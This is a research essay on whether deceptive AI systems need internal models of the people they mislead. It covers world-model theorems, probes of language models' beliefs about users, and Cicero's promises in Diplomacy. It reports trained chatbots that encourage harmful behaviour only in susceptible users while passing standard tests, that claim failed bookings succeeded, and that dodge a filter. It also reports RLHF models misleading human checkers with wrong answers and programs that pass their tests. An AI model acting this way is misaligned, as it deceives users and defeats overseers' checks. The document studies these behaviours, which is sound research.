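Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, argues that a good regulator need not be a model of its system if modelling means working out the system's variables from information about them. The theorem's proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so a regulator that merely copied what it saw would count as a model. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, likewise objects that the principle's definition of an internal model covers systems that don't use one. He thinks a model must make predictions that represent the system and that the agent can use to guide its behaviour, which is close to the idea of an explicit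 model.

### Two ways to repair it

In Wentworth's repair, the regulator learns about the system before it finds out what it has to do, so it has to store what it learned until then.

Suppose the car seller talks to a buyer in the morning and chooses his lie in the afternoon. If he knows he'll be choosing between "no damage" and the repair story, he needs to remember only whether the chance that she hasn't inspected the car is above or below 58.3%. But if he may have to choose between other pairs of lies, each with its own break-even point, he needs to remember more. If there are enough pairs that any two different probabilities have a break-even point between them, he has to remember the probability itself.

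Wentworth proves a general version of this under four conditions. The regulator makes the best possible decisions, its information arrives in stages, it stores as little as it can, and it may later face a sufficiently rich set of tasks. Its stored information is then equivalent to the probability of each state of the system given the evidence. This is a real model, although the theorem doesn't determine how the regulator encodes it. But the conditions are strict. If the seller didn't have to minimize what he stored, he could remember the whole conversation and work out the probability when he needed it. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extends this work to outcomes that are partly random, as people's reactions to a lie usually are.

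Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, keep the claim that every good regulator has a model but change what having a model means. In their theorem, a regulator is good if, from some starting point, it keeps things within an acceptable range indefinitely, as a thermostat might keep a room between 19°C and 25°C. An observer can always interpret such a regulator's internal states as beliefs about its environment, which the regulator updates in response to what it senses. Each belief is a set of states that the environment might be in.

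However, the observer supplies the interpretation, and another observer might attribute different beliefs to the same regulator. The model may also be trivial. If the teenager says "library" every Friday out of habit, an observer might credit him only with the belief that his parents are in a state where the story works. Someone who examined him would find only the habit. So although this theorem applies very widely, it gives no reason to expect that a deceiver contains a picture of its target that someone could read.

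### Agents that can achieve many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) give a stronger result in *General agents contain world models*. They reject the good regulator theorem partly because it would count a regulator that did the same thing in every state as a model. They define a world model as an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from each state of the environment to each other state. They prove that anyone can work out such an estimate from the behaviour of an agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals.

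The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that the probability of an action leading from one state to another doesn't change over time. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, has at least two actions, and never chooses at random.

A goal can consist of several sub-goals that the agent has to achieve in order, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's *depth*. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as asking a maintenance robot to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer. The agent's *failure rate* δ limits its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must achieve it at least 60% of the time. The limit has to hold for every goal up to some maximum depth *n*.

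Let *p* be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and *p̂* the estimate extracted from the agent. The theorem says that

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √[2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

When δ is small and *n* is large, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to δ/√*n* + 1/*n*.

If *p* is 30% and the maximum depth is 201, the estimate from a perfect agent is within 4.6 percentage points of the truth, and the estimate from an agent with a failure rate of one half is within 6.5 points. But for an event with a probability of 1%, even the perfect agent's estimate could be wrong by one percentage point, so it might not distinguish a rare event from an impossible one. A deceiver this capable might not have learned that parents occasionally ring the library.

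Richens and colleagues also prove that agents with only immediate goals don't need a world model. Even if such an agent always makes the best choice, nobody can use its choices to infer anything about the size of any one probability. A seller who tells the repair story because it is more likely to work would do the same whether the two lies worked 60% and 50% of the time or 6% and 5%. He could also tell it if both lies worked equally often, so his choice is consistent with either lie having any success rate from 0 to 100%.

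### Reading an estimate from the agent's choices

The proof of the main theorem includes a procedure for extracting the world model. Richens and colleagues describe it for environments in general, but suppose the environment is a person and we want to know how likely the agent thinks she is to believe a certain lie. The procedure would go as follows:

1. Offer the agent two goals. For either one, it has to tell her the lie 100 times, starting from the same situation each time. It achieves the first goal if she believes the lie at most *k* times and the second if she believes it more than *k* times.
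2. Make the agent commit itself with its first action, for example by pressing a red button for "at most *k*" or a blue one for "more than *k*". The observer needs to see only which button it presses.
3. Start with *k* = 0 and increase it by one at a time. "More than *k*" gets harder and "at most *k*" gets easier.
4. Note the *k* at which the agent first presses the red button, and take (*k* − ½)/100 as the estimate.
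5. Repeat this for other lies, situations and reactions.

Suppose she really believes the lie 30% of the time. At *k* = 29, the chance of "more than 29" is 54%, so a perfect agent presses the blue button. At *k* = 30, the chance of "at most 30" is 55%, so it presses the red one. This gives an estimate of 29.5%. An agent with a failure rate of 0.2 might switch one step too early or too late, making the estimate 28.5% or 30.5%.

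Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. With goals up to a depth of 50, the average error in the extracted probabilities was 0.157 for the least trained agents and 0.034 for the most trained. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem didn't guarantee any accuracy, but the procedure still worked fairly well.

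These agents planned with an explicit model that the researchers had built them to learn. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover such a model from behaviour, but it did not test agents built without one. Deeper goals hardly helped with the least trained agents, whose average error was still 0.155 at a depth of 600, probably because these agents were themselves wrong about their environment. According to Richens and colleagues, if an agent acts consistently on its own model, the procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes. If a deceiver misunderstood its target, the procedure would therefore recover its mistaken model of the target.

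### Random choices and hidden states

A language model doesn't meet all of these assumptions, because it often chooses its words partly at random and can't see what its user believes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to partly hidden environments.

If the agent presses each button with some probability, the estimate comes from the point at which it becomes more likely to press the red one. The failure rate now has to be below one half. Otherwise, an agent could choose a button by coin toss, pursue the corresponding goal as well as possible, and succeed at least half as often as the best agent, even though we could learn nothing from its choices. The largest possible error also grows, from 5.1 to 8.1 percentage points in the example with 100 lies, a true probability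 of 30% and a failure rate of 0.2.

Cifuentes also shows that the agent only needs to be good at much simpler goals, such as a choice between getting the target to believe the lie *r* times in a row and getting her to reject it *s* times in a row. If she believes it 30% of the time, a perfect agent prefers three rejections in a row (a 34% chance) to getting her to believe it once (30%), but prefers that to four rejections in a row (24%). From those two choices alone, we can infer that the probability she believes the lie is between 27.6% and 31.8%.

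The extension to hidden environments is more surprising, because it holds even if the agent can't observe anything useful. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof have no deadline, so the agent can act at random until the right situation comes up. It only has to work out which goal it is more likely to achieve, and it might achieve a goal without knowing it.

This works only if the goals refer to the real state of the environment, such as what the target believes. If they refer to what the agent observes, such as what the target says or whether she pays, a perfect agent may not need to know the hidden probabilities. That is a serious limitation for deception, because sales and users' ratings are observations, and a system may learn from those.

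### What a deceiver has to remember about one target

In these theorems, the agent knows which environment it is in, or at least faces only one, but a deceiver often has to find out what kind of person it is talking to. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that faces one of several environments without being told which. If two environments look the same at some point but require different actions there, a nearly optimal agent's memory must differ between them.

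The car seller shows how this might apply to deception. Suppose every buyer eventually asks, "Is it in good condition?" The best answer works on 90% of buyers who haven't inspected the car and 80% of those who have. A seller who comes within 10 percentage points of both figures must choose the right lie at least 80% of the time for each kind of buyer. If the question doesn't reveal which kind of buyer is asking, he must rely on something he remembers from earlier in the conversation. Someone who could read his memory could therefore tell the two kinds apart at least 80% of the time.

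The theorem of Yamin and colleagues gives the same figure. It measures how different the seller's memories of the two kinds of buyer are on a scale from 0, for no difference, to 1, for no overlap. With no discounting of later rewards, the difference here is at least

1 − 0.1/0.5 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.6,

where 0.1 is how far he may fall short of the best possible success rate and 0.5 is the smaller of the two losses from choosing the wrong lie. If the two kinds of buyer are equally common, a difference of 0.6 lets an observer guess correctly 80% of the time.

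This brings the theorems closer to what people examining AI systems hope to find, because the information concerns the particular person in the conversation. But it may be only one fact about her, and the seller might remember it as an instruction to tell her about the garage. According to a second theorem, an observer can decode the probabilities of different reactions from the agent's memory if that memory is good enough to predict the results of a rich set of tests. That condition comes close to assuming that the memory contains a model.

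### Which deceivers the theorems cover

Applied to deception, the world-model theorems cover an agent that can produce many different reactions in its target, including long sequences of reactions, nearly as reliably as possible. They do not cover narrow deceivers, such as mimics, or deceivers that want only an immediate result. They also establish little about a deceiver that pursues one fixed aim, however skilfully, because the procedure works only on an agent that will adopt any goal the observer gives it.

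The assumptions also fit people badly. The agent in the example has to tell someone the same lie 100 times, but that person will probably remember the first attempt when the agent makes the second. If the person's memory is part of the environment's state, the agent can't return them to an earlier state, so the theorems of Richens and colleagues and of Cifuentes no longer apply.

A chatbot could avoid this problem by starting again with a new user each time. But the extracted probability would then be the share of users who believe the lie, which describes a typical target. The observer would learn more about an individual only if the chatbot could sort its users into kinds and the observer repeated the procedure for each kind.

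Even where the theorems apply, the agent need not contain a part that predicts the target. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A printed list with "blue" for every *k* up to 29 and "red" from 30 onwards would give the same estimate of 29.5%, although that number appears nowhere on it. A neural network's internal activity determines its policy, so the information must be somewhere in that activity, but it could be scattered across many separate rules of response.

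### Predicting reactions without identifying beliefs

A deceiver can predict perfectly how someone will react without knowing what she believes. If the teenager's parents don't ring the library, they may believe his story, or they may suspect the truth and prefer not to have it confirmed. He could predict that they won't ring without knowing which is true.

Sometimes two explanations predict the same reaction to every possible message. Suppose the judge thinks that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when the probability of guilt reaches 50%. She will convict if the evidence is at least 7/3 times as likely to appear when the defendant is guilty as when he is innocent. A second judge, who thinks that 50% are guilty but convicts only at 70%, needs equally strong evidence. The two will therefore reach the same verdict on any evidence, although the first thinks guilt is less common and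 the second is more reluctant to convict.

A prosecutor who knew the 7/3 rule could predict every verdict from either judge. The extraction procedure might recover those predictions from the prosecutor's choices, but nobody could tell from the predictions what the judge believed about defendants. The same problem arises in deception, because the argument about target models concerns what the target believes, and different beliefs can lead to the same behavior when paired with different desires.

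Other reactions could distinguish the two judges. Suppose somebody offers each a bet that wins £15 if the next defendant is guilty and loses £10 if he is innocent. The first judge expects to lose £2.50 and the second expects to gain £2.50, so if they care only about the money, the first refuses and the second accepts. A prosecutor who wants only convictions has no reason to find out which judge he is facing, but an agent that had to predict bets as well as verdicts would need to tell them apart. The more kinds of reaction a deceiver has to predict, the fewer combinations of belief and desire will fit them all.

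## Do language models represent the beliefs of the person they mislead?

The world-model theorems use only an agent's choices. With a language model, researchers can also record the network's internal activity and look for information about its user. They have found that language models hold information about their users' traits, and that some track what a character in a story has seen. There is much less evidence about whether a language model that misleads its user uses a representation of what that user believes.

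### What a language model infers about its user

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, looked for 13 user attributes in three fairly small language models. Some are demographic, such as gender, education and income, and others concern the user's attitude, such as whether they trust AI and whether they mean well. To measure each model's view of the user, accurate or not, the researchers showed it a conversation, asked it multiple-choice questions about the user, and recorded the probability it gave to each answer.

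They then ran two copies of the same language model. The first copy read the conversation, and an added component compressed its internal activity into 128 numbers. The second copy received only these numbers, which another component inserted into its internal activity, and a question about the user. The researchers trained the two components until the second copy answered much as it would have after reading the conversation. Any information it had about this particular user must have come through the 128 numbers.

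Probes could recover the language model's opinions of the user from these numbers with macro-F1 scores of 0.66 to 0.68. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1, penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and gives rare and common categories equal weight. The numbers come from activity that the researchers recorded before asking about the user, so the model already holds much of what decides its answer when the question arrives. In the secret-number game, by contrast, the language model picked its number only when the user asked for it.

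Earlier probes seemed far more accurate. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B and displayed the readings to users while they chatted. The best probes were right 98% of the time about age, 94% about gender, 96% about education and 97% about socioeconomic status. But these probes were trained and tested on conversations in which language models played users with assigned traits, and the models may have revealed those traits more often than real people would.

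Holmov and colleagues tested a similar worry about another earlier method, which puts explicit cues about the user into the prompt. Probes trained this way scored 0.98 or 0.99 on new prompts with such cues, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. The scores of Chen and colleagues' probes might drop less because they were trained on longer, more varied conversations, but they could still be well below 94% accurate with real users.

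It can also be hard to know where in the network to look. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes an experiment in which users mention a fact about themselves and ask for the summary box of an imaginary Wikipedia article about them, which requires the language model to infer details like gender, occupation and religion. The researchers found that it didn't store these inferences at a fixed position in the text. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to extract a language model's beliefs about its user from its internal activity, and report that this works better than asking the model directly.

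A user's age or education may help a deceiver guess what the user believes, but neither is a belief. A chatbot could represent the income and politics of the teenager's parents without representing whether the parents know when the library shuts.

Trust in AI is more relevant, because a deceiver has reason to care how sceptical its target is. But Holmov and colleagues found that the language models barely distinguished trust from three other attributes: good intentions, tolerance of errors and a friendly style. The 128 numbers changed in nearly the same direction between a sceptical user and a trusting one as between a malicious user and a well-meaning one. On average, the directions for the four attributes had a cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means identical. A deceiver that represented people this way would have trouble telling a wary customer from a hostile one.

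The representation of the user was also largely the same for everyone. Holmov and colleagues estimate that only about 20% of it was specific to the user. The rest described a default user, whom the probes classified as a middle-income European man with no politics, no strong emotions and good intentions, though only the good intentions with high confidence.

### Keeping track of who saw what

Beliefs are harder to study than traits because researchers need to know which beliefs the language model should attribute to someone. In a story, they can decide this themselves.

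Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, wrote simple stories about two characters. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and neither character sees what the other does. The researchers then ask what Carla believes the cup contains. Llama-3-70B, a language model from Meta, seems to find the answer in four steps:

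1. As it reads, it labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the label "second drink" together with the labels of the character and container that go with it.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it carries their labels to the end of the text, looks back for the place where the same two labels are stored, and retrieves "second drink".
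4. It uses that label to look back again, this time for the drink itself, and answers "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. To test it, they copied the language model's internal activity from another story into the original one. In the original story, the answer is coffee, the second drink. The other story reverses the order of the characters and uses new drinks, so the answer is tea, the first drink. When the researchers copied the activity at the end of the text from a late layer, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied it from an earlier layer, between the 34th and the 52nd, it answered "beer", the first drink in the original story.

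Beer is the wrong answer to both stories, but it is what we would expect if those layers contain only the label "first drink", because the first drink in the original story is beer. It would be a strange mistake if the language model were carrying the name of a drink forward. This makes the experiment much better evidence for the proposed mechanism than a probe would be.

Some of the stories also say whether one character can observe the other. If Bob can't see what Carla is doing, the right answer to "What does Bob believe is in Carla's cup?" is "unknown". The language model appears to give the sentence about visibility its own label, which it later uses to look back for information about the character Bob observed. When the researchers replaced the model's internal activity for "cannot observe" with its activity for "can observe", the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of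 the drink. The researchers are less sure what information this lookback retrieves.

Such a mechanism could be useful to a deceiver, because whether Bob saw Carla fill the cup is the same kind of fact as whether a buyer has seen the damage to a car. But Prakash and colleagues used only stories about which the language model already answered questions correctly, and who could see whom was explicit in the text.

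Chatbot users differ from Bob in that they rarely say what they have and haven't seen, and nobody asks the chatbot what they believe before it replies. The chatbot would have to work out those beliefs unprompted, and o3 did badly in MindGames when it had to find out for itself what its target knew. A language model might therefore follow a story perfectly and still ignore what its own user knows.

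The lookback mechanism also suggests that a chatbot might not store conclusions about its user's beliefs. Prakash and colleagues point out that a language model processes a story before it receives the questions, so it is useful to store labelled pieces of information and combine them when necessary. If a chatbot processes a conversation the same way, its network may contain what the user has said and seen, but researchers might not find a conclusion about what the user believes until a reply depends on it.

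### Information that the language model doesn't use

A probe can read information from a language model accurately even if the model doesn't use that information. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) give an example in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. The researchers trained probes on Mistral-7B to tell whether a character like Noor would accept a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". The probes did no better than chance in most of the places they tested in the model, but in some they were right more than 80% of the time.

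Yet when Mistral-7B had to choose between two answers about what such a character believed, it was right in only 33% of the stories where the belief was false, below the 50% expected from guessing. The network contained information about the character's belief, but that information often didn't affect the answer.

To find out whether a language model uses a piece of information, researchers can change it and see whether the output changes. Zhu and colleagues did this by pushing the network's activity in various directions. One was the direction that their probe had used to read the character's belief. Another came from a probe that read the character's belief and the facts together, and it stood for "the character believes this, but it is false". Mistral-7B then gave the right answer in the following shares of cases:

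| Direction of the push | True-belief stories | False-belief stories | Both versions of a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Character's belief | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Character is mistaken | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The direction that was good for reading the character's belief had no effect when the researchers pushed along it. Pushing along the last direction doubled the success rate on false-belief stories. It also caused some mistakes on true-belief stories, as we would expect if it made Mistral-7B readier to treat everybody as mistaken. But that can't be the whole effect, because the share of stories the model got right in both versions also nearly doubled.

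Chen and colleagues found a milder difference between reading a network's activity and changing it. Their most accurate probes read the activity just after the words "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another trait. Probes that read it at the end of the user's last message were two or three percentage points less accurate. However, using these probes to change the network's activity altered the chatbot's answers in the intended way for 93% to 100% of test questions, compared with 80% to 93% for the more accurate ones.

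Such experiments need controls, because a large enough push in any direction will change what a language model does. Holmov and colleagues changed the 128 numbers to make Llama-3.1-8B assign its user to a different category, for example female instead of male. This worked in 78% of tests, compared with 21% when they derived the push from the network's uncompressed activity and 13% for a random push of the same size. But the model's answers about other attributes also changed 37% of the time, so the effect wasn't limited to the attribute they targeted. Changing the intentions the model attributed to its user also affected how often it refused the same request. Changing the gender it attributed to the user had about as little effect on refusals as a random push.

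A chatbot's internal representation of its user can affect whether it misinforms them. When a user asked Chen and colleagues' chatbot about travelling to Hawaii, it suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers changed its internal representation of the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said that no direct flights were available, which was apparently false. But the chatbot needn't have predicted what the user would believe, since a learned association between poorer people and cheaper flights could have had the same result.

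### Changing a user's beliefs inside the network

A better test would change a representation of something the user knows or believes. Suppose a chatbot is selling the damaged car, and it tells most buyers that there is no damage but tells those who have looked underneath that a garage repaired it. The researchers would look for a representation of whether the buyer had looked underneath, and change it without changing the conversation. If the chatbot then told the other lie, while random changes and changes to its representation of the buyer's age made no difference, this would be good evidence that it used its representation of the buyer to choose its lie. If the lie stayed the same, the chatbot might be responding directly to certain words in the conversation, or the researchers might have changed the wrong representation.

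None of the experiments above does this, but some work on sycophancy comes closer. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) describes probes for what a language model assumes about its user, such as whether the user wants emotional support. When the researchers shifted the model's activations along the directions the probes found, it validated users more or less depending on the direction. So its assumptions about the user seem to influence how sycophantic it is. But wanting support is a desire, not a belief, and a comforting reply doesn't have to contain anything false.

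*THESIS-MoE* (2026) concerns beliefs that users state in their questions. It compares a language model's answers to the same question with and without the user's opinion, and counts only the difference as sycophancy, because an answer the model would have given anyway isn't flattery. Researchers can also use the comparison to find a direction for the stated belief and subtract it from the network's activity. The belief is the user's own, but because they state it openly, the language model can agree with it without inferring anything about them or predicting how they will react.

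Researchers can also look for deception in a model without checking whether it represents the beliefs of the person being deceived. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) applies probes to deception as a behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B. Even a perfect probe of this kind might show that a chatbot was deceiving someone without showing what beliefs it attributed to that person.

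### Misleading only the users who fall for it

Training experiments provide another kind of evidence. If a language model learns to mislead people because this earns it better ratings, we can ask what it must have learned about them.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over multiple rounds on ratings of its conversations with users simulated by language models. In one set of conversations, which resembled therapy, the users were tempted to do something harmful, such as abusing drugs. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but a few rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the harmful behavior.

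Even when only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, the chatbot learned to encourage them and to behave properly with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from before the training, so the tests did not reveal the problem, though the chatbot was not necessarily trying to hide it.

This requires the chatbot to be quite accurate about one fact. Suppose encouragement gets a good rating from 90% of susceptible users and 10% of the others, while sensible advice gets one from 20% and 80% respectively. If 2% of users are susceptible, the chatbot would receive the following shares of good ratings:

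- sensible advice for everyone: 78.8%
- encouragement for everyone: 11.6%
- encouragement for susceptible users only: 80.2%

Encouraging a susceptible user raises the chance of a good rating by 70 percentage points, and encouraging anyone else lowers it by the same amount. So if a chatbot encouraged more than about 2% of the users who weren't susceptible, it would get fewer good ratings than one that gave everyone sensible advice, even if it recognised every susceptible user.

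This level of accuracy was probably easier to reach in the simulation than it would be with real people. Each conversation began with a description of the user, which another language model had written to make susceptible users seem gullible or too dependent on their therapist and the others seem independent. Williams and colleagues report that the exact difference between the two kinds of description didn't matter, and that the chatbot still targeted susceptible users who weren't described as gullible.

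Since the chatbot treated the two kinds of user differently, its internal activity must have differed between them, but it need not have represented what they believed or predicted how a message would change their minds. It could instead have learned to respond to certain descriptions with encouragement, as a dog might learn to whine near the one person who always gives in. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

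They also let a version of the chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. It reasoned differently about the same user depending on which of the two kinds of description it was given. It usually justified harmful replies as good for the user, and was quite often willing to manipulate them for their supposed benefit. This looks like planning based on a view of the user, but the researchers hadn't used written reasoning during training, and they caution that it may not reflect how the chatbot chose its replies.

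In another set of conversations, users asked the chatbot to book something for them. The booking system returned an error that users couldn't see, and the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. This lie depends on what users can observe, but the chatbot didn't need to know anything about each individual, because no user could see the error. It could have learned the rule "never mention the error" from ratings alone.

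The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations with harmful replies from the training data. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and started trying to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination. This tactic worked on users and got past the filter, but again the chatbot could have learned it by trial and error.

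### Misleading whoever checks the answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested their language models on real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with people rating a language model's outputs. A separate reward model learns to predict these ratings, and the language model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

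In one task, the language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program to solve a problem. The researchers paid 35 people to check the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students to check the programs, with ten minutes for each. They did this for outputs from before and after the training. RLHF barely increased the share of correct outputs, but the share that people approved rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points. People also became worse at judging them:

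| Task | Judgements that were wrong | Incorrect outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The language model received no information about the person who would check its work. At most, it could have learned about the typical checker, and in the programming task the researchers supplied most of that information. In a pilot study, they had noticed that students tried each program on two or three simple examples, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. After training, some of its incorrect programs passed every test the students wrote, although it had never seen those tests. As with the firefly's glow, the process that produced the misleading output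 could fit it to the target without the model predicting anyone's reaction.

Williams and colleagues point out that a chatbot can usually learn something about its users from the conversation and exploit their individual weaknesses, but it normally doesn't know its paid raters, so with them it can only do what works on average.

Later work has cast serious doubt on the results about stories. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the language model had received only the beginning of each story. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the examples left out information it needed to answer the question. The reward models hadn't seen the stories, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the language model ended up choosing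 the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both the language model and the general reward model the full stories, and made other changes, including using a newer language model. The language model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of staying at about 50%. They report that Wen's team defended limiting the information as realistic, since human raters often don't see everything either.

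This check covered only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. When Chandna and colleagues kept the newer language model but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore seems to explain why the original language model couldn't learn to be right, but it may not fully explain why the training made it more misleading.

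If the criticism is correct, the language model in the story task was in a similar position to Michael, who persuaded Gertrude that the bridge was safe without having any belief about it. The model argued for answers it often couldn't check, to people it had no information about, and they accepted more of its mistakes than before. Its arguments only needed to resemble those the reward model scored highly.

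Some of the programming results may also have a simpler explanation. Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made the incorrect programs harder to read, which forced the students to rely on their tests. But the language model could write only 384 tokens per program, and Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have encouraged it to write densely to avoid being cut off. If so, it could have learned to write less readable programs without any pressure to confuse their readers.

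Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval can reward misleading people, and they say this has already happened in commercial systems because of training on user feedback. They doubt whether Wen and colleagues' experiment shows it happening with paid raters under normal conditions.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading outputs with a probe. An earlier version of the method had worked almost perfectly on a language model that other researchers had trained to write flawed programs when it saw a trigger. The probe did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own language models. They conclude that deception researchers build in on purpose may look different internally from deception that arises by accident. But a language model that can't distinguish its wrong outputs from its correct ones may not contain anything for such a probe to detect.

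## Could the knowledge be divided between parts, or held only in rules of response?

If researchers look inside a deceiver and find no model of its target, they may have examined the wrong part. Alternatively, the deceiver may have only rules that make it act as if it had a model, or its knowledge of the target may be spread so widely that no part smaller than the whole contains it. Some of these possibilities are more compatible than others with the argument that deceivers need models of their targets.

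### A part that predicts and a part that writes

Cicero, a program that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, is a good example of a divided system. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory in Europe. Before each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, and then all move at once. Players don't have to keep their promises. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that Cicero scored more than twice the human average over 40 online games.

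Cicero has a planner, which predicts what the other players will do and chooses Cicero's moves, and a language model, which writes the messages. The planner gives the language model an "intent", which lists Cicero's planned moves and the moves to propose to the recipient.

The planner combines two things to predict a player: how people usually moved after similar conversations, and which moves would benefit the player. In simplified form, the predicted probability of a move *a* is proportional to

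*τ*(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/*λ*),

where *τ*(*a*) is how often people would make the move, *Q*(*a*) is its value to the player, and *λ* is larger the more closely the planner expects the player to follow human habits. Suppose England promises to retreat, and 80% of people who made that promise would keep it while 20% would attack. If attacking is worth 0.02 more to England, on a scale where outright victory is worth 1, and *λ* is 0.01, the planner expects an attack with a probability of 65%. If *λ* is 0.1, it expects one with a probability of only 23%. Either way, it never has to decide whether the promise was a lie.

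The planner also accounts for what each player has heard. It predicts what each player will do from the board, recent moves and that player's own conversation with Cicero, so it doesn't assume that a victim knows about an attack Cicero has arranged with somebody else.

A filter then uses similar predictions to screen some of the messages. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that the part that writes messages produces eight candidates. The system predicts how the recipient would move after each one and calculates how well Cicero's planned moves would then turn out. If the candidates differ enough, it discards the worst three and picks one of the others at random. This closely resembles the comparison of reactions that a deceiver must make according to the argument for target models, and it happens outside the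 part that writes the messages.

The division isn't complete, though. The writer receives Cicero's conversations with all six other players, and Meta trained it on nearly 13 million messages from human games, so it may have learned a good deal about how people react. But it receives only one set of proposed moves for the recipient, not the planner's estimates of what else the recipient might do.

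### The dispute over Cicero's lies

Meta tried to make Cicero honest by basing its messages on the moves it planned to make. A member of the team said that Cicero would never intentionally backstab. Park and colleagues dispute this in *AI Deception*. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany that Germany would invade the North Sea. It then promised to support England if anyone invaded there, and afterwards told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated because Cicero planned the betrayal with Germany before making its promise to England.

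Cicero's defenders can reply that the planner computes a new intent whenever Cicero sends or receives a message. Cicero might have planned to help England when it made the promise, then dropped the plan a moment later. Every message would then match the plan at the time, and England would still end up deceived. This explanation depends on the plan changing just after the promise, which is harder to believe because Cicero also told Germany that England thought it had Cicero's support.

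The writer may also have departed from the plan. Brown and colleagues used another filter to catch messages that contradicted the intent, but it caught only 65% of them in a small test. A false promise could therefore come from a plan to deceive, a change of plan or a mistake by the writer, and we can't tell which from the conversation alone.

Another of Cicero's lies probably came from the writer alone. After a technical fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The planner reasons only about moves in the game, but the writer tended to invent details of a personal life because people often mention such things in the games it learned from. The excuse may still have made Cicero seem more human and so more trustworthy.

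Cicero may have misled people without any part of it planning to. Its filter favours messages that draw responses suited to Cicero's moves. Brown and colleagues designed it partly to stop Cicero from giving away its plans. If Cicero is about to attack England, a message that leaves England unprepared will score better than one that warns it. The part that writes messages may have produced that message by imitating friendly players, and the filter only compares scores.

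Cicero is not an especially good deceiver, however. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024), it won 20 of 24 games against people who knew that a computer was taking part. An automated check flagged 0.76% of its messages to humans as containing a commitment the sender later broke, compared with 1.2% of humans' messages to Cicero and 1.5% of their messages to each other. Only about half of the flagged messages were real cases, so these figures are rough. People still thought that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, twice the rate for messages from other humans.

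Cicero also persuaded humans to change their moves in only 10.9% of its attempts, while humans persuaded each other in 21.1% of theirs. In another 180 games, Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of Cicero play one another with different kinds of communication. The most useful kind gained a player only 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that decide the game) than random messages did, and that difference may have been chance. Playing France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8. Cicero apparently wins mostly by choosing good moves, so it illustrates how deception can be divided between parts, but not how a very skilled deceiver would work.

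### Hiding the truth from oneself

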